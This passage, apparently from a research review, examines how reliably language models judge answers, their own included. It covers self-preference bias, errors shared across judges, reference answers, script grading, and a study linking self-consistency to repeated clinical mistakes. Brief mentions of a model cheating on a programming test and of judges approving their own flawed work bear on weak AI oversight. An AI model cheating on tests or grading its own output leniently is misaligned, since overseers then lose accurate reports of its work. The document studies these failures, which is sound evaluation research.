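A confession can reveal that a model ignored a word limit or cheated on a programming test, since the evidence is in the conversation. It can also report the model's doubts about an answer. But honesty doesn't help with an error that the model doesn't recognise. For example, a model that is sure Monroe was the third president won't report that answer as a mistake. Self-grading depends mostly on the ability to find such errors, whereas the confession method addresses a model's willingness to report failures it already knows about.

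### Grading the same answer again

A judge may also give a different verdict when it grades the same answer again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models from 2024 and 2025 grade the same material three times with the same prompt and settings. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was consistent with the article it summarised. In another, they compared two chatbots' conversations and named the better one or declared a tie.

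Krippendorff's alpha measures how well each judge agreed with itself, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A common threshold for good agreement is 0.8. On the summaries, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.33, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.63, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.79. With two possible verdicts, these scores mean that two gradings of the same summary differed in at most about 34%, 19% and 11% of cases, respectively. All three judges were less consistent on the conversations. Even Qwen3-32B, the most consistent, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

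These reversals are much more frequent than the 0.7% to 6.8% that Weng, Feng and Xie found at temperature zero. Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge steadier, but on the summaries it didn't make any of the three more accurate. A majority vote of three gradings helped a little:

| Judge | One grading | Majority of three | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
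| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The percentages are balanced accuracies, the average of sensitivity and specificity. We can use them to calculate the potemkin rate of a hypothetical model that answers every question correctly and judges as well as these models did. The rate would be 0.41 for a judge like Qwen3-32B, or 0.39 with a majority vote, and 0.82 for a judge like Llama 3.1 70B. The closely related Llama 3.3 70B also had a potemkin rate of 0.82, but the tasks are so different that this may well be a coincidence.

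Scores on a scale have similar problems. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that the judges' ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale.

### What these error rates do to a self-graded test

The counts from Oh and colleagues give a rough estimate of the rate the potemkin test would have reported for their three models on trivia. The estimate uses the earlier formula, $1-(1-e)(s+c-1)$, where $e$ is the share of wrong answers, $s$ is sensitivity and $c$ is specificity. It assumes that every altered answer is wrong and that the judge grades its own answers and the altered ones the same way it graded the answers in the study.

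| Model (2023) | Own answers wrong | Rate with a perfect judge | Rate with the measured judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21% | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| PaLM 2 | 34% | 0.34 | 0.95 |

Judging errors account for about three quarters of GPT-4's rate. PaLM 2 answered two thirds of the questions correctly but would look little better than random grading.

The calculation probably overstates the false alarms. At these error rates GPT-4 would reject 28% of its own answers, but it rejected only 7.7%. Some of Vicuna's answers were rambling, which may have led to more rejections, and GPT-4 may favour its own answers. Using the observed figure lowers GPT-4's potemkin rate to 0.28 if the 7.7% refers to all its answers, or 0.37 if it refers only to the right ones.

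Missed errors may be more common than assumed in the table. Oh and colleagues measured sensitivity on questions the judge could answer, but a model grading itself has to catch errors on questions it got wrong. Tsui's results also suggest that models catch far fewer of their own errors than planted ones.

Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong. When it grades its own answers, it notices 10% of these errors and rejects 8% of its right answers. It also catches 80% of planted errors. In every 100 ordinary answers, it rejects 2 wrong ones and about 6 right ones, so about three quarters of its rejections are false alarms. It misses the other 18 errors. Neither its success on planted errors nor its potemkin rate would reveal this. The potemkin rate is 0.28, which might seem plausible for a model that is wrong a fifth of the time.

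## Do models favour their own answers, and would another judge do better?

A judge may approve a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or because it favours text its own model wrote. Researchers call the second tendency self-preference, or self-enhancement bias (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026). A judge shows self-preference only if it rates its own model's answers higher than their quality warrants. If a strong model prefers its own answers to a weak model's nine times out of ten, its answers may be better that often. Measuring self-preference therefore requires an independent assessment of quality, such as one from an answer key, a script, human raters or other judges.

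In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had models from 2023 judge news summaries. They found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it tended to favour them. Later that year, Koki Wataoka, Tsubasa Takahashi and Ryokan Ri reported significant self-preference in GPT-4 and suggested a simpler mechanism. Judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text to which the judge assigns high probability. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity because the model picked probable words when writing it, so a judge could favour its own text without recognising it.

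### Favouritism or uncertainty?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies did not control for guessing. Self-preference is harmful when a judge votes for its own answer even though the other answer is better. But the judge got most of those questions wrong when it answered them, so it may not know which answer is right. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer about half the time.

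In their control, the researchers take, for example, a mathematics problem that a model got wrong and a rival got right. They record the probability that the model, as judge, votes for its own wrong answer over the rival's right one. They then replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model and record the probability that the judge votes for that. The judge has no answer of its own to favour in the second comparison, so they count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

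Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments with this control, using nine datasets and 16 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. The table shows some of their results. The "another model's" column is calculated from the other two.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
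| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

In the last row, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own worse summary than for another model's worse summary, which reverses the original finding on news summaries. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so its errors could affect this result.

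*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reports that uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and that about half of the tests lose statistical significance after controlling for it. The lay summary published with the paper describes the 89.6% as a share of reported instances, but the table of results is consistent with it being the average percentage by which controlling for uncertainty reduced the measured preference, excluding the news summaries. That average includes reductions of more than 100%, for judges that voted for another model's wrong answer more often than for their own. These reductions offset tests in which a good deal of self-preference remained.

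Most of the remaining difference was in larger models. On mathematics, code and MMLU, the three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters still had an average difference of 10 points, while the two with 3 billion averaged −3. People would be more likely to choose models like the larger ones as judges.

For a self-graded test, the control is more useful for choosing a remedy than for measuring the size of the problem. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong MMLU answers 65% of the time, whatever the cause. It would still vote for wrong answers 42% of the time if they came from another model, so favouritism explains only about a third of these errors.

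### Verdicts on single answers

In these experiments, the judge chose between two answers, whereas in self-grading it gives a verdict on one. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied yes-or-no verdicts by twelve models from 2025. They first used criteria that a script could check, such as whether a reply avoids commas or whether a program passes a particular test. They counted how often the judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. Dividing the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers gives a ratio, which is 1 if there is no self-preference.

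On instructions such as avoiding commas, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two significantly. On code, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 20.2 for GPT-5. Qwen 3 235B had a ratio of 0.8, so it was no more lenient with its own programs than with others'.

GPT-5's ratio is so large partly because it is a good judge. It predicted test results correctly 97% of the time, so it rarely missed an error in another model's program, and dividing by that low miss rate gives a large ratio. Its own errors may also be harder to spot. To allow for that, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups, but gpt-oss-120b's fell to 1.1 in the hardest group.

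Even with this grouping, GPT-5's errors may be especially hard for GPT-5 to catch. If it misreads a problem when writing a program, it may well misread it again when predicting whether the program will pass. Roytburg and colleagues' control could help here too. If GPT-5 also approved another model's program with the same mistake, the cause would be the misreading rather than favouritism.

Pombal and colleagues also found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they assessed one at a time. Results from comparisons therefore probably overstate favouritism in self-grading.

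### Holding the answer fixed

Another way to separate favouritism from quality is to have several judges assess the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from 2026 answered 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did. The difference averaged 1.22 positions out of a possible seven, and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

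The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5, which is closer to what a self-grading judge does. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own answers 0.67 points more than the other judges gave them, Claude Opus 5 gave its own 0.02 more, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own 0.75 less. But Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, so it may just give low scores to every model.

We can correct for a judge's strictness by subtracting the average difference between its scores and a common reference. Pombal and colleagues did this for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, using the majority verdict of five models as the reference. GPT-5 still overrated its own answers by more than 4 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by almost 11. The two Llama 4 models showed no strong self-preference.

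Ansari and colleagues' physician review is still incomplete, so we don't know whether a judge or the other seven models ranked that judge's answers more accurately. A model could also favour its own answers without recognising them. If its standard for a good answer includes citing many sources, it will write answers that do and later rank them highly for that reason.

Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't prevent self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the same questions. The potemkin test's grading prompt also hides where an answer came from, but that probably does little to reduce the bias.

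In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared judges' preferences with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of the twelve combinations where the judge had written one of the answers or was related to the model that had, it favoured that answer by 5 to 11 percentage points. The bias didn't simply follow authorship. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, favoured its own answers by 10 points but was biased against GPT-4's by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B was slightly biased against its own. Self-preference averaged 5.7 points on overall quality and 1.7 on safety.

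However, *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, reports no strong tendency for judges to be lenient with their own model family. The evidence for self-preference is strongest when a judge compares answers on matters of taste, and depends heavily on the model and the task when a judge gives a single verdict on a question with a definite answer.

### How favouritism would change a self-graded rate

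In a self-graded test, a judge that favours its own model's text will mark more answers correct. For ordinary answers this means fewer disagreements, because the judge misses more errors and raises fewer false alarms. But the model also wrote the altered answers, and if the judge favours those too, it will accept more planted errors, each of which counts as a disagreement.

Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong, and every altered answer contains a real error. An impartial judge would miss 40% of all errors and reject 10% of the right answers. A judge that favours the model's answers would miss 60% of all errors and reject 5% of the right answers.

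| | Impartial judge | Judge that favours its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Right answers rejected (of 80) | 8 | 4 |
| Altered answers accepted (of 100) | 40 | 60 |
| **Share of ordinary answers rejected** | **20%** | **12%** |
| **Potemkin rate** | **0.60** | **0.72** |

Favouritism makes the model look better if we count only rejected ordinary answers, and worse if we use the potemkin rate. But the potemkin rate wouldn't change if favouritism reduced disagreements on ordinary answers by as much as it increased those on altered ones. A high or low rate therefore doesn't show whether a judge favours its own answers. To find out, researchers would have to give the same judge other models' answers, with similar errors, and compare the grades.

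On ordinary answers, the evidence that judges miss more of their own errors is stronger than the evidence that they reject fewer of their own right answers. Pombal and colleagues measured the first effect but not the second. In the trivia study by Oh and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected far fewer of its own answers than its error rates on other models' answers would imply, which hints at the second effect.

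Favouritism may also be weaker for altered answers. A model told to introduce an error may have to use wording it would otherwise be unlikely to produce. If judges favour familiar text, as Wataoka and colleagues suggest, that wording would make planted errors easier to catch than errors the model makes unprompted.

### Two models can make the same mistake

Having a different model grade the answers removes self-preference in the strict sense, but the new judge may have learned the same falsehoods.

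Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

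Faulty answer keys may explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two good models can both give the right answer, and the analysis will count it as a shared error. As models become more accurate, a larger proportion of their apparent errors comes from the key. Both leaderboards use versions of MMLU, and the original MMLU has known errors.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. Each judge accepted an answer if it matched its own. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong.

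Such a judge can still be much better than self-grading. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. A second model of similar ability gets 8 of those 80 wrong. It also gets 10 of the other 20 wrong, and on 6 of those it gives the same wrong answer as the first model. If the second model rejects every answer that differs from its own, it catches 14 of the 20 errors but also rejects 8 right answers, so more than a third of its rejections are false alarms. If the first model instead compared its answers with a second attempt that came out the same, it would catch no errors.

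Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested a design closer to self-grading. Nine judges from 2024 marked free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as correct or wrong, without seeing a reference answer. The models being judged also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave the researchers a measure of accuracy. They used the same multiple-choice results to measure how similar each model was to each judge:

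$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models would choose the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would do so. If two models agree on 70% of questions and independent ones would agree on 50%, their similarity is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would.

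All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this preference was deserved, because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a capable judge. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%.

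Choosing another model from the same family is unlikely to help much. In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. That average includes judges ranking their own answers, but we can roughly separate the two effects. Compared with judges from other families, let a model rank its own answers $a$ positions higher and its sibling's answers $b$ positions higher. Then

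$$\frac{a+b}{2}=1.27 \qquad\text{and}\qquad a-\frac{b}{7}=1.22$$

The second equation subtracts $b/7$ because the sibling is one of the seven judges in the 1.22 comparison. The solution is $a\approx1.4$ and $b\approx1.2$, so a model seems to favour its sibling's answers almost as much as its own.

### Do current models still share errors?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. The models judged 400 pairs of answers from a benchmark for judges, and each picked the right answer 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean that they erred independently. The researchers convert such a correlation $\bar\rho$ into an effective number of independent judges:

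$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}=\frac{3}{1+2\times0.56}\approx1.4$$

A unanimous vote by these three judges is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

Faulty labels could also explain much of this correlation. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and each judge independently misjudged 4% of the pairs, the judges would appear to be about 92% accurate and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels, but on weaker judges, whose own mistakes far outnumber the label errors. Experts could settle the question by rechecking the pairs on which all three judges disagreed with the label.

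Adding judges that make different mistakes doesn't necessarily help. The errors of leading models and smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time. A majority vote of six leading and five smaller models was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own.

Mikhailov and colleagues found that a majority vote of their five best judges, all from 2024 and 2025, did slightly worse than the best one alone. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. Judges from the same family agreed with each other barely more than judges from different families. Pombal and colleagues had better results with a panel of five model families. It reduced self-preference without eliminating it and was at least as accurate as its members.

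The problem may extend beyond ordinary language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares them with models built specifically for such decisions and reports that both make many of the same errors. The cause is unclear. Both may read the grading criteria too literally, or the human raters may have applied conventions that the criteria don't mention.

If an outside judge rejects a right answer, the judge made the mistake, not the model under test. An outside judge is therefore better for estimating how often a model answers wrongly, but it can't show whether the model contradicts itself.

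### Giving the judge the answer

A reference answer makes grading much easier. A judge that would itself name James Monroe as the third president can still mark "Monroe" wrong when the reference answer is "Thomas Jefferson".

In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, graded short answers from four models, including itself, by comparing them with reference answers. To check the grades, two people independently labelled 400 of the answers, 200 written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 200 by GPT-4o. The grader agreed with one person on 98.8% of these answers and with the other on 96.2%, while the two people agreed with each other on 97.5%.

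Agreement was about the same for both models' answers, so there was no sign that Gemini favoured its own. But this was a small side check with 200 answers per model, and it could easily have missed a bias of two or three percentage points. It also covered only short answers in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. An explanation can be right without resembling the reference, so we expect more false alarms on longer answers.

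The main difficulty with a self-graded test is getting reference answers for the related questions. If the model writes them, they will contain the same false beliefs as the answers being graded. Researchers can avoid this by generating questions whose answers they can work out independently, for example by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem and recalculating the result. They could also base the questions on a document that states the answer.

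### Letting a script decide

For some questions, a script can replace the judge, which avoids favouring any model's style. Chauhan and colleagues ran model-written programs on test cases to see whether they worked. Roytburg and colleagues did the same for code, and used exact matching for mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

Scripts would also work for some of the concepts in the potemkin paper. A short program can find every Pareto optimal outcome in a payoff table, and another could answer the question about the cousins by tracing both people back through a family tree. But no simple script can decide whether a Reddit post shows naive cynicism or whether an explanation of a historical event is complete.

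A script checks only what its author thought to include, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. If the model under test writes the script, the script may also contain the model's own errors, such as a wrong definition of Pareto optimality. A person who knows the subject should check the script, but this takes far less work than grading by hand, since one script can grade thousands of answers.

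## Are models that agree with themselves more reliable?

Self-grading shows only whether a model agrees with itself, while an outside judge or a script can show whether its answers are right. Self-grading is therefore useful as a guide to reliability only to the extent that consistency and correctness are correlated. They may be correlated across models but not across one model's concepts or answers, or the reverse. A developer choosing between two models wants to know whether the more consistent one makes fewer mistakes. A hospital that has already chosen a model may want to know whether it is safest on the concepts it applies most consistently. Someone reading a single answer wants to know whether it is more likely to be right if the model gives it every time.

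Papers use "self-consistency" for two different measures. Answerer-judge consistency is how often a model's judgement of its own output matches what the prompt asked for. Repeated-sample agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times.

### Twelve tests of answerer-judge consistency

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, which Mancoridis and Hitzig presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, succeeds the 2025 potemkin procedure. It covers ten models, most of them from 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large.

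The tests start from questions in five benchmarks: MMLU, the reasoning benchmark BBH, and three with a more practical focus (MedicalQA, GDPval and FinanceQA). The model names the concept behind each question in at most three words, which produced 491 concepts in all. It is then prompted to write something about the concept that has a given property, and in a separate query it judges whether the result has that property. The study contains 3,951 of these write-and-judge pairs, or about 33 per model on each of the twelve tests.

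The tests fall into three families:

- **Changed questions (two tests).** In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that none of the options is right, then adds "None of the above". For example, "What is 3 + 5?" might become "What is 3 + 15?" with the old options. The model then has to solve its own question, and is consistent if it picks the new option.
- **Explanations (four tests).** In one, the model gives a right answer with an incomplete explanation, then says whether the explanation is incomplete. GPT-5.1 recommended admitting a man with lung disease and a fever to hospital, gave some of the reasons, and then said that its reasoning was incomplete, which counts as consistent.
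- **Examples and properties (six tests).** In one, the model names an example of a concept and lists attributes that the example has. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the six-yard line at a football stadium and described it as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important. It then denied that the example had all of these attributes.

As in the 2025 procedure, an inconsistency doesn't show which output was wrong. GPT-5.2 picked its own "None of the above" option only about 30% of the time, although it had answered the original questions correctly. It may have failed to solve the new questions, or written questions for which one of the old options was still right.

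### Correcting for chance

A model that guesses will agree with itself more often on some tests than on others. Mancoridis and Hitzig therefore rescale each result:

$$C_{\text{adj}}=\frac{C-p}{1-p}$$

Here $C$ is the share of consistent results and $p$ is the share expected from guessing. A corrected score of 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked its "None of the above" option 77% of the time. With five options, guessing would give 20%, so the corrected score is (0.77 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.71. On a yes-or-no test, where guessing gives 50%, the same 77% would give a corrected score of only 0.54. For yes-or-no tests, the corrected score equals 1 minus twice the share of disagreements, which is the same doubling as in the 2025 study.

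The table shows the results for all ten models together on the ten yes-or-no tests.

| What the prompt asked for | What "yes" means | Consistent | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right explanation | Both are right | 83% | 0.66 |
| A valid example | It is valid | 94% | 0.89 |
| An example with true attributes | All the attributes hold | 89% | 0.78 |
| A list of examples | All of them are valid | 80% | 0.60 |
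| A list of properties | All of them hold | 89% | 0.77 |
| Right answer, wrong explanation | The explanation is wrong | 79% | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong explanation | Both are wrong | 90% | 0.79 |
| Right answer, incomplete explanation | The explanation is incomplete | 46% | −0.08 |
| An invalid example | It is invalid | 83% | 0.67 |
| An example with a false attribute | Not all the attributes hold | 96% | 0.91 |

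Faulty instructions may explain some of the inconsistency. The prompt that asks for lists of examples illustrates the task with the concept "tulip" and the list "rose, sunflower, daisy", none of which is a tulip. A model that follows this pattern will write a bad list and then correctly reject it when grading.

Individual models differ much more than the averages suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 confirmed its own lists of true attributes only 39% of the time but always detected when it had planted a false one, so it seems to grade strictly. Mistral Large has a different weakness, recognising only 28% of its invalid examples as invalid.

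The correction for chance assumes that a guessing model says "yes" half the time, so it doesn't account for a model that tends to say "yes". In every test in the table, "yes" is the consistent verdict, so a model that always said "yes" would get a perfect score. In the 2025 tests, a judge that always gave the same verdict scored no better than chance. The 2026 suite guards against a judge that approves of everything, because such a judge would answer "no" when asked whether its invalid examples were invalid. Excluding the test of incomplete explanations, the models' consistency averaged 87% both when "yes" meant approval and when it meant finding a fault. But a habit of saying "yes" would raise both averages, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate it from consistency.

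GPT-4o may say "yes" too readily. In the 2025 study it misclassified nearly a third of its own examples and non-examples, yet in the 2026 suite it agreed with itself almost perfectly on several tests about examples. A bias toward "yes" would produce both results, because the correct answer to half of the items in the earlier test was "no". But the concepts and prompts also changed between the studies, so this explanation is only a guess. Asking each question both ways ("Is this a valid example?" and "Is this an invalid example?") would show whether it is right.

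### What counts, and how stable it is

An instance counts only if the model finds a single concept behind the question. It failed to do so in 15% of cases, including a question about which tribe Crazy Horse led, which tests only recall. If the benchmark question is multiple-choice, the model also has to answer it correctly, which ruled out 13%.

Two more preconditions apply to particular tests. The "None of the above" test is excluded if the model judges that the extra option would make no sense, which happened in 25% of cases. For instance, if a question asks which of three books is leftmost and lists all three, one of the options must be right. Tests of explanations are excluded if the model refuses to write what the prompt asks for, which happened in 8% of cases. For example, GPT-5.2 refused to give a false explanation for advice about exercise.

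These exclusions are sensible, but they mean each model's score comes from a somewhat different set of questions. The models also choose the concept labels, so two models may test different concepts based on the same question.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then checked whether malformed outputs could explain the inconsistencies. They had GPT-5 Pro check the format of 200 outputs, and it flagged 37. They reviewed ten of the flagged outputs and ten of the others by hand and found no violations of the instructions. If more than about eight of the 37 had been malformed, this review would probably have found at least one, so malformed outputs are probably rare. However, they checked only the format, not whether a "wrong" explanation was really wrong or whether a rewritten question really ruled out the old options.

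They also ran 200 instances five times each. On average, 92.3% of the runs of an instance gave its most common result. Coin tosses would give 69%, because at least three of any five must match. The results are therefore fairly stable, but chance still affects them. Stability was lowest for one of the tests with changed questions (85.3%) and for incomplete explanations (85.9%).

### More consistent models repeated more clinical mistakes

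To test whether more consistent models are more reliable, Mancoridis and Hitzig used mistakes that Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues had collected from simulated medical consultations in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025). One model played the patient and another the doctor. In one consultation, the "doctor" suggested a common type of antidepressant to a patient who was taking ibuprofen, and said there were no major interactions. In fact, the combination raises the risk of bleeding in the stomach and intestines.

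Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the mistakes and turned each into a short message from a patient that might provoke the same mistake in another model. Proniakin and colleagues kept the messages that led GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to repeat the mistake. Medical experts then reviewed 299 of these and confirmed 215. The experts did not validate the scores, because a model decides whether each tested model has repeated a mistake. GPT-5.2 repeated 47% of the mistakes, GPT-4o 85% and Mistral Large 87%.

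Mancoridis and Hitzig grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as seizures or chest pain. This gave them 440 pairs of a model and a concept. For each pair they calculated the share of mistakes that the model repeated, its average corrected consistency $C$ on the twelve tests, and its accuracy $A$ on questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. They then estimated how the expected share of repeated mistakes, $Y$, depends on the other two:

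$$\log\frac{Y}{1-Y}=\beta_0+\beta_1A+\beta_2C$$

The coefficient on consistency, $\beta_2$, was positive (1.116), meaning that more consistent models repeated more mistakes at the same exam accuracy. For example, if a model repeats 70% of the mistakes, a model with a consistency score 0.2 higher would be expected to repeat about 74%. The researchers call this the consistency dilemma. Developers want a model whose checks match its answers, but such models were more prone to these mistakes.

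The strength of the evidence depends on which results we treat as independent. If we treat each concept as a separate piece of evidence, the p-value is below one in a million. But pairs from the same model have a lot in common, and allowing for this as well (two-way clustering) gives a p-value of 0.036.

Even that may be too optimistic, because the method tends to understate uncertainty when there are few models. The paper lists ten models for this analysis, but it also mentions dropping Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and 440 is one short of nine times 49. Both suggest that the analysis used nine models. With nine, a common adjustment for small numbers raises the p-value to about 0.07.

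In the 2025 study, the models that contradicted themselves most also tended to do best according to human labels. Only seven models had those labels, so the agreement is between two small samples.

### What might explain the link

The data are observational, so something else, such as general ability, may make some models both more consistent and more prone to these mistakes. GPT-4o, for example, is older than GPT-5.2 and repeated far more of the mistakes. The analysis controls for exam accuracy, but that averages 90% and probably misses many differences between models. The collection also includes only mistakes that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated, which makes these two look worse than they would on a neutral set.

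The result also depends heavily on the test of incomplete explanations. Without that test, the coefficient falls to 0.617, with a p-value of 0.236 under two-way clustering. Leaving out any other single test gives a coefficient between 0.93 and 1.30.

Mancoridis and Hitzig suggest that this test resembles a common triage mistake, in which a model gives roughly the right advice but leaves out when to seek emergency care. But a model passes the test by recognising that its explanation is incomplete. If the test measured the weakness behind these triage mistakes, we would expect models that pass to make fewer such mistakes, not more.

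Thorough models may instead fail the test because they have difficulty writing an incomplete explanation. When told to give an incomplete justification for a diagnosis of a girl's knee pain, GPT-5 cited her age, her sports injury, her symptoms and where the knee was tender, then denied that the explanation was incomplete. The test counts this as an inconsistency, although a doctor might well agree with GPT-5. A model that has difficulty leaving out reasons may also be less likely to omit a safety warning, which would produce the observed link.

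The example in the prompt shows how hard it is to judge whether an explanation is complete. The question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the answer is 11, because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. That explanation is complete, because every number from 2 to 24 that isn't divisible by 2 or 3 is prime. But according to the paper, a full justification would also have to rule out other divisors, such as 5.

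A tendency to say "yes" could also produce the link. This tendency would raise a model's consistency score, probably most on unclear questions, such as whether an explanation is incomplete. It might also make the model too ready to go along with a patient. In one of the clinical cases, a patient with heart disease and chest tightness asked if it was "really anxiety". The model replied that the symptoms were very consistent with anxiety, and mentioned emergency care only for new or severe symptoms. The physicians confirmed that this was a mistake.

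The study is good evidence against treating consistency as a sign of safety when choosing a model, but much weaker evidence that a less consistent model would be safer.

### Between concepts within one model

The link disappeared when the analysis compared concepts within the same model. Mancoridis and Hitzig gave each model its own baseline, so only differences between its concepts counted, and the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). Knowing that a model was consistent about seizures but not chest pain therefore didn't help predict which it would handle badly.

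This doesn't rule out a link, because the consistency scores for single concepts are very noisy. The spread of the scores suggests that each pair took each test only once, so its score averages at most twelve single results. If a pair's results on the twelve tests were unrelated to each other, the scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the actual figure is 0.21. Most of the differences between pairs could therefore be chance, and that much noise could hide even a strong link. The typical pair also has few mistakes, the equivalent of fewer than two per concept.

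The scores are much more reliable for a model as a whole than for a single concept, because a model's overall score averages over all 49 concepts. Finding a model's weak concepts this way would require many more runs of each test on each concept.

### Is an answer more likely to be right if the model repeats it?

For single answers, researchers have mostly studied repeated-sample agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, all from 2025. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course collected the answers, asking a model each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

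Ding compared the share of samples that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but was only 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher on AIME than on GPQA, perhaps because wrong answers on AIME can scatter over many numbers rather than GPQA's three wrong options.

The table shows how much it helps to know that at least 80% of the samples agreed on a GPQA question.

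| Model (2025) | Most common answer right, all questions | Right when at least 80% agreed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 72% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 0.20 |

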